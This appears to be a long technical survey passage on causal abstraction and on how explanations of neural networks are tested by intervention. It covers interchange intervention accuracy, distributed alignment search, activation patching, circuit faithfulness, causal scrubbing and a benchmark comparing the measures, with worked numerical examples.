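Beckers and Halpern call a model that meets these conditions a $\tau$-abstraction. A strong abstraction must also have a low-level counterpart for every intervention on $H$, and must match $L$ under every low-level intervention that has a counterpart, not just a chosen few. Some sensible models can't meet this standard. Suppose $L$ records the velocity, height and mass of an object, and $H$ records its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, since velocity and height are still free, so the derived $\omega$ maps this intervention to no intervention on $H$. But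 doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the models disagree. Beckers and Halpern exclude interventions on mass alone, which makes the energy model a valid $\tau$-abstraction.

### Giving each high-level variable its own parts

Setting one high-level variable can also limit the values another can take. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, $L$ is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and $H$ has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and one for the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels.

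Constructive abstraction, the strictest of their notions, rules out such overlaps. It is a strong abstraction in which the variables of $L$ divide into separate groups, one for each variable of $H$ and possibly one left over, and $\tau$ determines the value of each high-level variable from its own group alone. Beckers and Halpern expected this notion to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic one.

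Another example is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where two advertisements may influence the vote. The simpler model $H$ keeps the advertisements, the number of votes in favour from each group, and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total in $H$, but fixing one person's vote has no counterpart. $H$ can use totals because the result depends only on how many people voted in favour, so different ways of reaching the same total have the same effect.

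The leftover group contains the unmapped variables. Setting one of these leaves every state of $H$ possible, so the derived $\omega$ maps that intervention to no intervention on $H$. This means $H$ is valid only if setting the variable has no effect on the mapped variables. Under constructive abstraction, a modeller therefore can't leave $M$ out of a chain $X \to M \to Y$, because setting $M$ changes $Y$. Exact transformation permits leaving $M$ out, as long as nobody intervenes on it.

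Some groupings of variables fail whatever equations $H$ uses. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ form one group and $X_2$ forms another. Each group affects the other, so $H$ would need a causal loop, which their definition of a causal model doesn't allow.

### Groups of neurons

Geiger and colleagues apply the theory to neural networks. They omit probability because the networks they study are deterministic. They show that any such grouping amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that correspond to the same value in $H$.

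They illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute

$$Y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad Y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and the output is half their sum. For inputs 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues drop $Y_3$, merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and reduce the pair to a single bit, which is 1 if the first input is at least as large as the second. The resulting $H$ outputs the first input if the bit is 1 and the second if it is 0.

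They present this as a constructive abstraction, and it gives the right output for every pair of inputs, but it fails when a tester overrides the bit. If the network runs on 4 and 7 with $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ replaced by 3 and 0, their values from the run on 7 and 4, it outputs $(3 + 0 + 11)/2 = 7$. The matching change in $H$ sets the bit to 1, and $H$ outputs 4. The network uses the size of the difference, $Y_1 + Y_2$, and never uses which number is larger. The bit lumps together differences of every size, much as $T$ lumped together different diets. An $H$ with the middle variable $D = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the output $(x_1 + x_2 + D)/2$ passes the same test.

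Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand to fit a given explanation, $H$. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. $H$ checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons correspond to the first check and another four to the second. The paper's accompanying code confirms that the network and $H$ agree when a tester replaces the values of either group, or both, with values from runs on other inputs (interchange interventions). With 81 possible inputs, there are $81^3$, or 531,441, ways to choose the original input and a source for each group. The match is exact for these interventions but isn't a claim about any others, such as overwriting the later hidden neurons. Those neurons aren't mapped to any part of $H$, though the signal passes through them and overwriting them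 could change the answer.

In trained networks, a feature is often spread over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other features, so features may not have separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues address this by first redescribing the network. For example, if a program stores the number 472 in one variable, an engineer can overwrite the tens digit to get 492. Overwriting two different digits gives the same result in either order, and overwriting the same digit twice leaves the later value. Setting ordinary variables has the same two properties, and Geiger and colleagues prove that any family of edits with these properties behaves like setting variables in some redescribed system. So the tens digit can count as a variable even though the program never stores it separately.

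In one example network, two hidden neurons have the values $0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2$ and $0.94x_2 - 0.34x_1$. Neither neuron represents a single input, but rotating the pair by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each can then form its own group. A match is weaker evidence for the simpler model when the tester has more freedom to choose such redescriptions.

### Measuring how far off a model is

Few useful simplifications are exact. The running example in Beckers and colleagues is El Niño. $L$ has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, $H$ has one variable for each, and the version of $H$ that other researchers had learned from data was only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues measure the error as

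$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U}\; \max_{i,\,u}\; d\Big(\tau\big(L(u,i)\big),\; H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between states of $H$, and the researcher chooses which distance to use. The error is the largest gap between the two routes over all allowed interventions and draws, using the map between draws that makes this largest gap smallest. It is zero exactly when $H$ is a $\tau$-abstraction of $L$. If the draws have known probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the gap over the draws but still take the worst intervention. For cases where small errors are acceptable, they also offer a version that measures how often the gap reaches a chosen threshold.

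The alternative is to average over interventions as well, drawing them from an intervention distribution $\Pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \Pi,\; u}\Big[\,d\Big(\tau\big(L(u,i)\big),\; H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The general measure in Geiger and colleagues allows this average or any other statistic of the errors.

A worst-case error of $\alpha$ guarantees that $H$ is off by at most $\alpha$ for every allowed intervention. An average error gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose there are 100 diets that bring total cholesterol to 200. In 99 of them $A = 150$ and $B = 50$, and in the last one $A = 50$ and $B = 150$. An $H$ that predicts $R = 250$ is right about 99 diets and off by 300 about the other. If $\Pi$ gives each diet the same probability, the average error is only 3. In general, with an average error of $\varepsilon$, an intervention that has probability $p$ under $\Pi$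 can have an error as large as $\varepsilon / p$, which here is $3/0.01 = 300$. The average puts no limit on the error for interventions that have probability zero under $\Pi$.

The average error can also differ from every error $H$ makes. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which $L$ adds two whole numbers and $H$ adds only multiples of ten. Suppose $H$ first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, $L$ gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while $H$ gives $10 + 20 = 30$. $H$ is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. It is right for the other 55, so its average error is 4.5.

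Judging a model by its worst-case error also has drawbacks. In the example of the 100 diets, a model that predicts $R = 100$ has a worst-case error of 150, so it scores better than the model that predicts 250, even though it is off by 150 for every diet. The worst intervention may also be one that nobody would perform. For example, an account of room temperature shouldn't fail because a person could in principle bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, since heaters with fans don't work that way.

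Beckers and colleagues propose a compromise. For each high-level intervention, they average $H$'s error over the low-level ways of carrying it out, weighted by how likely each one is. They then score $H$ by the high-level intervention with the largest average error. Unlikely ways of heating the room to 70°F therefore have little effect on the score, but $H$ scores badly if it is badly wrong about heating the room to 90°F. This seems the better choice when people will use $H$ to choose among interventions, since they may pick any of them but have little control over exactly how each is carried out.

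The choice of $d$ also matters. Beckers and colleagues leave it open because one researcher may care about a variable that another ignores. Rischel and Weichwald object that a researcher who knows the intended use well enough to choose a distance could simply test $H$ on that use. They prefer a general-purpose measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a result from $L$ (translated by $\tau$) on heads and from $H$ on tails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the result gives about the coin toss. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, and the distance is its square root. This measure avoids an arbitrary choice but ignores how large an error is. If the true risk score is always 250, a model that always gives 249 and one that always gives $-50$ are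 both at distance 1.

*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also bases its error on the Jensen–Shannon measure. It computes an error for each interventional distribution, takes the largest as the overall score, and calls an abstraction consistent if that score is zero.

Consistency is easy to achieve if $H$ contains almost no information about the system. A model with one variable that never changes agrees with every system under every intervention. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) therefore warns against aiming for consistency alone and tentatively proposes a second score for the information that the abstraction loses. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) examines both quantities together.

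### When simplifications follow one another

Modellers often simplify in stages, for example from transistors to logic gates and then from gates to instructions. If each stage is an exact transformation, so is the whole. But under some measures of error, small errors at each stage can produce a large error overall.

Rischel and Weichwald demonstrate this with a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further one removes the influence of the first. They compare the models' predictions when both machines are at their top setting of 100, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how one distribution differs from another. The two simplifications have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the final model's error relative to the original is 1.52, more than twice their sum. The original gives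 a 39% chance that the temperature is above the lowest point on its scale, and the final model gives almost none. They also show that two simplifications with arbitrarily small errors can produce an arbitrarily large total error.

With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the same stages have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that under their measure the total error never exceeds the sum of the stage errors. The proof needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and never grows when both distributions are processed in the same way.

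The second condition can fail when distances are measured in ordinary units. Suppose someone replaces $L$ with a faster simulator that gets $A$ and $B$ right to within 10 units each, then summarises them as $N = 2A - B$. If $A$ is 10 too high and $B$ is 10 too low, $N$ is 30 too high. Beckers and colleagues show that when an exact abstraction follows an approximation, the original error must be multiplied by the largest factor by which $\tau$ stretches it. If the exact abstraction comes first and $H$ is then approximated, the only error is that of the approximation.

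A simulator is usually an imperfect model of a real system, and the same reasoning can link $H$ to that system. Rischel and Weichwald argue that if experiments have bounded the error of $L$ relative to the real system, adding the error of $H$ relative to $L$ gives an upper bound on the real-world error of $H$ without new experiments. The actual error of $H$ may be smaller, even smaller than that of $L$.

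## How is an explanation of a neural network tested by intervention?

Suppose a neural network has learned to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, without error. Someone proposes that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$ to the result. The proposal can be written as a high-level model $H$, with $S := x + y$ and then $T := S + z$. The proposer must also specify which part of the network holds $S$, such as one hidden neuron. The Stanford AI Lab uses such a network to introduce the standard test, the interchange intervention.

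The tester picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Running $H$ on the source input gives $S = 9$. The tester then runs $H$ on the base input but replaces $S = 3$ with $S = 9$, which changes the output from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$. To check this prediction, the tester runs the network on the source input and records the neuron's activation, then runs the network on the base input and overwrites the neuron with the recorded activation. If the network outputs 12, the two models agree on this test. The tester doesn't need to know how the neuron encodes a 9, because the source run supplies the right activation.

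An output of 6 would mean that the neuron makes no difference here, and 15 would suggest that it carries the whole sum. An output of 12 fits a neuron that carries $x + y$, but it also fits one that carries $x + z$ or $y + z$, because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base. The source (2, 4, 7) is a better choice. It differs from the base by 1, 2 and 4, so each combination of inputs that the neuron might carry gives a different output, and only $x + y$ gives 9.

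### Scoring many swaps

Testers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and $H$ give the same output. If $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ a base input, $s$ a source input and $Z$ the place in the network that supposedly holds $S$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,L_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

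Here $L_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $Z$ is set to the value it took on $s$. The IIA is one minus an average error of the kind defined earlier, where the distance is 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 otherwise. The pairs are drawn from the intervention distribution $\Pi$.

Measuring IIA is a stricter test than checking answers, because a network can get every ordinary input right and still have a low IIA. But IIA compares only final outputs, so it leaves several things unchecked. For example, suppose $Z$ is a pair of neurons, one holding $x$ and the other $y$, and a later layer adds them. Replacing the pair's values with those from another input transplants both numbers, so every output is as predicted, even though the network hasn't computed $S$ at that point.

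Swaps at $Z$ also don't directly change the unmapped variables. If a neuron outside $Z$ carries $z$ and the explanation lists it as having no effect, the IIA for $S$ can still be 100%. Only a separate faithfulness test, which alters that neuron, would reveal the mistake.

The test misses more errors when the network's output is coarse. If the network reports only whether the sum is above 10, the swap from (4, 5, 6) should change its answer from "no" to "yes", but a faulty swap that produced 11 or 50 would do the same. With two possible answers, a useless explanation may agree with the network about half the time, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline.

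### Finding where a variable is

A tester who swaps the wrong neurons may reject a correct $H$. Trying every group of neurons is impossible in a large network, since a layer of 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ subsets. The Stanford AI Lab describes narrowing the search with probes, which are small models that predict a variable from activations. It also describes methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the output.

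Even a complete search fails if the variables don't have separate neurons, as in the earlier network whose two neurons each mix two inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests a network of this kind that checks whether both inputs are 1. Its hidden neurons are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input from the source should make both inputs 1 and the answer "true". But copying $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network answers "false". If the tester rotates the activations by 20 degrees to separate the inputs, replaces the first coordinate with the source's and rotates back, the sum is $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, and the network answers "true".

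In that example the right angle is obvious from the weights. For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations in the base and source runs, $R$ a rotation, and $P$ the operation that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. DAS replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big),$$

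where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. In words, it rotates both vectors, copies $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotates back. It then compares the network's output with the one that $H$ predicts and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights and $H$ stay fixed throughout. When $k = 1$, the formula becomes $h' = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1, so the swap changes the activations along a single direction.

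In the first experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the earlier task with two pairs of objects and tested the same two-step $H$. The best rotation had an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. They measured these scores on the data they used to train the rotation.

They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So despite the perfect score, the subspace held the two words rather than a computed relation between them, much like the pair of neurons holding $x$ and $y$. The same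 check on the equality network scored 0.51, about chance, which suggests this network did compute whether the objects match.

### Results on language models

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply DAS to a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. It also extended the method to learn the number of coordinates, $k$, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

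Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses, all of which solve the task perfectly. The scores below are for the best location DAS found for each hypothesis.

| What Alpaca might compute | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
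| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the amount | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses are compatible, since the first is part of the second. The scores for the other two are unimpressive compared with their baselines, though they look respectable alone. A rotation that Wu and colleagues trained on one price range had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range not used in training. Rotations for the second hypothesis still scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

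These transfer tests matter because DAS can find usable directions by chance. In an untrained model of the same kind, which couldn't do the task, DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69. That was about as good as always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts. They also warn that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent. The network may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate, or nobody may have thought of the right $H$.

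By 2025 researchers had begun to compare methods on shared tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs and hidden test data. One task has multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a brown box is. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, which uses the letters A to D, and second in the source question, which uses P to S. Without intervention, the model answers D to the base question. Replacing its position variable with the one from the source question should change the answer to B, while replacing its letter variable should change it to Q. If both questions used the letters A to D, either replacement should give B, and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

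In Llama-3.1 8B, a language model, DAS had an IIA of 91% for the position variable at the best layer, compared with 68% for swapping the layer's whole activation vector. Both methods reached 100% for the answer letter. The advantage of DAS is not surprising, because it uses $H$ to learn its directions. Selecting among the features of a sparse autoencoder worked no better than selecting among ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. This result was more surprising, because many researchers had hoped that the features would match meaningful concepts.

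The benchmark also tests whether models carry the one when they add. The units digits produce a carry in $17 + 25 = 42$ but not in $30 + 47$, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best DAS score was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues regard as no better than chance. These models may not use a carry variable, or they may encode it non-linearly.

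Entrants in a competition on the same benchmark tried non-linear methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding a non-linear step raised the best score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 64% to 79%, but left the score for the carry at 65%. They caution that a flexible enough method may find variables that the model doesn't have, and call for more checks.

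DAS was still in regular use in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronouns and reports IIA. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns single directions for grammar and replaces IIA with a measure based on odds. The measure compares how much a swap raises the probability of the source's answer with how much it lowers the probability of the base's answer, so it can detect a shift too small to change the output.

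The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a carry variable in two versions of a model, using four-digit problems in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, one version gave the predicted answer after 1.6% of swaps and the other after 12.5%. So DAS doesn't find every variable a researcher looks for, although the model could still encode a carry in some other way.

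### Where an explanation holds and where it fails

An IIA of 65% could mean that an explanation is somewhat wrong about every input, or that it is right about some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out, in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.
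2. Find a candidate location for the variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Swap the variable between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Link two inputs if the network matches $H$ both times, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The groups and the leftover inputs are the "buckets".
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, to check that the division isn't an accident of the sample and to learn what distinguishes the buckets.

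Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a logic puzzle. It had to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false depending on whether certain symbols in the prompt match. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They began with an $H$ that had a variable for the final answer only, and DAS found a location for it partway through the prompt with an IIA of about 0.78. In one bucket, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false, so the answer was $o_3$, while in the other bucket "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always true. The location evidently carried $o_3$, which is guaranteed to match the full answer only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false.

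Agreement within the second bucket is weak evidence, because every answer there is "true" and no swap should change it. The failures between buckets are more useful because they show which variable $H$ lacks. Li and colleagues added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which then separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. This supported the original formula over $(o_1 \text{ or } o_3) \text{ and } (o_2 \text{ or } o_3)$, which always gives the same answers but computes them from different intermediate values.

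In the second task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other contained questions about the middle six. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by examining each position by hand.

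A simple rule based on position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs among them were linked. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98% and 97%. The main bucket includes several positions, so many of its swaps should change the answer. The high score is therefore good evidence that the model uses position for those questions.

In the third task, Li and colleagues tried to isolate Llama-3.1 8B's representation of the language spoken in a city. They trained a version of DAS to change the language without affecting other facts, such as the continent. The resulting subspace had an IIA of 14.3% on new data, and only about 10% of the pairs were linked. The clean buckets were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent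 language in general. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would pass the same test.

The method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from. Li and colleagues tried it mostly on explanations with a single variable, and they expect large buckets with high scores to be harder to find when several variables interact.

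### Testing a set of components

Researchers often have no separate model $H$, only a claim that certain parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour. The simplest test is ablation, in which they disable a part and see whether the behaviour changes. They may set its activations to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to their values on another input. The last option has the advantage of using values the part takes in an actual run.

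If disabling part of a network makes a behaviour disappear, the network needed that part for the behaviour under those conditions. The result doesn't show what the part computes, just as disabling a transistor and stopping Donkey Kong didn't show what the transistor was for. If the behaviour survives, the part may still normally produce it, because other parts can compensate for the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found when they disabled layers.

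Activation patching instead restores parts of a run that has gone wrong. A common task uses an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and the model should supply "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with the names changed so that "Mary" is no longer the right answer. The measure $g$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts scores into probabilities. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, copies in the activations of the chosen parts from the clean run, and calculates

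$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $g$ is 3 in the clean run, $-1$ in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is $3/4$. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* limits the recovery to between 0 and 1, which hides cases where patching a part raises $g$ above its clean value or lowers it below its corrupted value.

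On this task in GPT-2 Small, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every set, and three heads did almost as well as thirteen. The other ten may still matter, because the three heads are "name movers", which act late in the calculation, and their clean activations already contain the results of earlier steps. High recovery shows only that the restored activations carry enough information to produce the answer, which earlier parts of the network may have computed.

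To test whether a set of parts can do the job with little help from the rest, researchers treat it as a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them. They run the network on an ordinary input but give everything outside the circuit its values from a different, counterfactual input. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(L) - m(\varnothing)},$$

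where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the counterfactual input. $C$ is the circuit, $L$ the whole network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit preserves none of the preference, and 1 means that it has the same preference as the whole network.

Faithfulness ($f$) can be above 1, because a circuit may omit parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, each combining results for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. One is the average of $f$, which measures how well the circuits perform. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which measures how far their behavior is from the network's. In the 2025 competition, the highest average of $f$ for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small was 2.43. On average,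 those circuits favored the right answer more than twice as strongly as the network does, so they are poor explanations of how strongly the network favors it.

Testing each connection exactly takes at least one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refinement that averages the gradients over several intermediate inputs did best overall in the benchmark. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits it found had an average distance from 1 of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. For hard science questions in Llama-3.1, the average distance was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

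Faithfulness is good evidence that a circuit's connections are enough to produce the preference when the rest of the network has counterfactual values. Mueller and colleagues stress that the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from working out who received the drink. Faithfulness also doesn't show what any component computes.

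Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about what the components compute. The researcher states which features of the input matter to each component, then replaces that component's activations with those from other inputs that share these features. If the claim is right, the network's behaviour should stay the same. For example, a researcher might run the adding network on (1, 2, 3) to test the claim that one neuron carries $x + y$, another carries $z$ and a third does nothing. The first neuron can take its value from (0, 3, 8), where $x + y$ is also 3, and the second from (5, 1, 3), where $z$ is also 3. The third can take its value from any input. The output should still be 6. If the first neuron really carries $x$ and the second $y + z$, the output will be $0 + 4 = 4$, and the claim fails.

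The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after many such replacements. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that, depending on the score reported, one can treat this as either a test of a simplified model or a measure of components' effects. A high score supports the claim that the details left out of the explanation don't matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the included details do. For example, an explanation that says every neuron depends on the exact input passes automatically, because it allows replacements only from the same input. Interchange interventions can detect some unnecessary details. If an explanation gives the idle third neuron a role in the sum, $H$ will predict that swapping its value changes the output, but the network's output will stay the same.

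## Which measures can tell a right explanation from a wrong one?

Researchers can learn how often a test passes a wrong explanation by trying it on systems whose right explanation they already know. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten such systems. For each, they wrote a low-level model $L$, a widely accepted high-level model $H$, and the map $\tau$ between them. They also made broken versions in which $H$ no longer fits $L$. They compared more than thirty measures, checking whether each gave a low error to the right explanation and a high error to the broken ones.

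| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles that attract and repel each other | A gas law | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two population sizes | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast in $H$ |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | The heat equation | Heat never spreads in $H$ |
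| Heat in two dimensions | A vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | The heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast in $H$ |
| Magnet | Atoms with magnetic spins | A rigid grid of spins | Neighbours interact twice as strongly in $H$ |
| Transformer | A small network that ranks numbers | The ranking program | $H$ ranks in reverse order |
| Fruit fly genes | Gene activity in six cells | A gene in one cell switches on another in its neighbours | $\tau$ points to the wrong cells |
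| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or logic gates | Logic gates or instructions | One bit of a register stuck at zero |

The 6502 has three pairs of models: transistors explained by gates, gates explained by instructions, and transistors explained directly by instructions. The fault sets the highest bit of the accumulator to zero, so a result of 200 becomes 72.

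Some of the broken versions are harder to spot. In one version of the adder, $H$ inverts the internal carry but corrects for it later, so the sum is always right. In others, $H$ stays the same but $L$ runs under conditions that $H$ doesn't cover, such as a gas at high density.

### Four families of measures

Observational measures compare the outputs of $L$ and $H$ on ordinary inputs. Mean squared error, for example, is the average squared difference between the two outputs. Agreement on these inputs is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The rival household model matches the original's records perfectly, even though in it heaters cause the weather.

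Functional measures compare how the outputs respond as the inputs vary. One of them uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variation in an output $Y$ among the inputs. The index of input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

the share of the variation that $X_i$ accounts for by itself. In the cholesterol example, where the risk score is $2A - B$, suppose the amounts of LDL ($A$) and HDL ($B$) vary independently and equally. LDL then has an index of $4/5$ and HDL has one of $1/5$. The indices are the same for $2A + B$, which wrongly makes HDL harmful, because variance ignores the direction of an effect. A comparison of outputs would catch this particular error.

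Information-theoretic measures test whether the internal states of $L$ contain information about the variables of $H$. Probing accuracy, for instance, measures how well a probe can predict those variables from the states. A high score shows that the information is there, but $L$ may never use it.

Causal measures compare the two models under interventions. They include interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the benchmark's own contribution, the causal abstraction error (CAE).

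### The causal abstraction error

The CAE is the average error defined earlier for approximate explanations, with interventions on unmapped variables added to $\Pi$. In its top-down form, a tester repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random how many variables of $H$ to set, which ones, and a value for each.
2. Pick a state of the corresponding parts of $L$ that $\tau$ translates into those values. If there are several, pick one at random.
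3. In some of the tests, also overwrite all the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models, translate the result of $L$ with $\tau$, and record how far it is from the result of $H$.

The third step is the faithfulness test, which overwrites the unmapped variables. $H$ stays unchanged because, under the explanation, these variables have no effect. If overwriting them shifts the translated result, the error goes up. Méloux and colleagues add Gaussian noise to continuous variables, add $-1$, 0 or 1 to whole numbers, and redraw true-or-false values at random.

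In the bottom-up form, the tester draws values for the parts of $L$ directly and uses $\tau$ to find the matching intervention on $H$. Both forms give a perfect explanation zero error, but they can give an imperfect one different errors. In the earlier election example, $H$ records only how many of a group's 33 voters are in favour. Top-down sampling makes every total from 0 to 33 equally likely. If bottom-up sampling sets each vote by a coin toss, the total is between 11 and 22 about 96% of the time. An $H$ that is wrong only about landslides would therefore have a much lower error under bottom-up sampling.

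The two forms also gave different scores in the gene network. When $H$ had the rule backwards, the top-down error was higher, which made the mistake easier to detect. When $L$ was noisy, bottom-up sampling produced higher errors for the right explanation, because it often picks values near the border between "on" and "off", where a little noise is enough to change the translation.

Méloux and colleagues prove that the total CAE of a chain of explanations, such as the three levels of the 6502, is at most the sum of the errors at each stage. This is the same kind of limit that Rischel and Weichwald prove. The proof requires the interventions at the different levels to match and uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

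### How the measures compared

Many of the measures apply to only some of the systems. For example, measures that compare paths over time don't apply to an adder. The causal abstraction measures worked on all the systems and were the best at separating right explanations from wrong ones. The score for separation was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong explanation gets a higher error than a randomly chosen right one.

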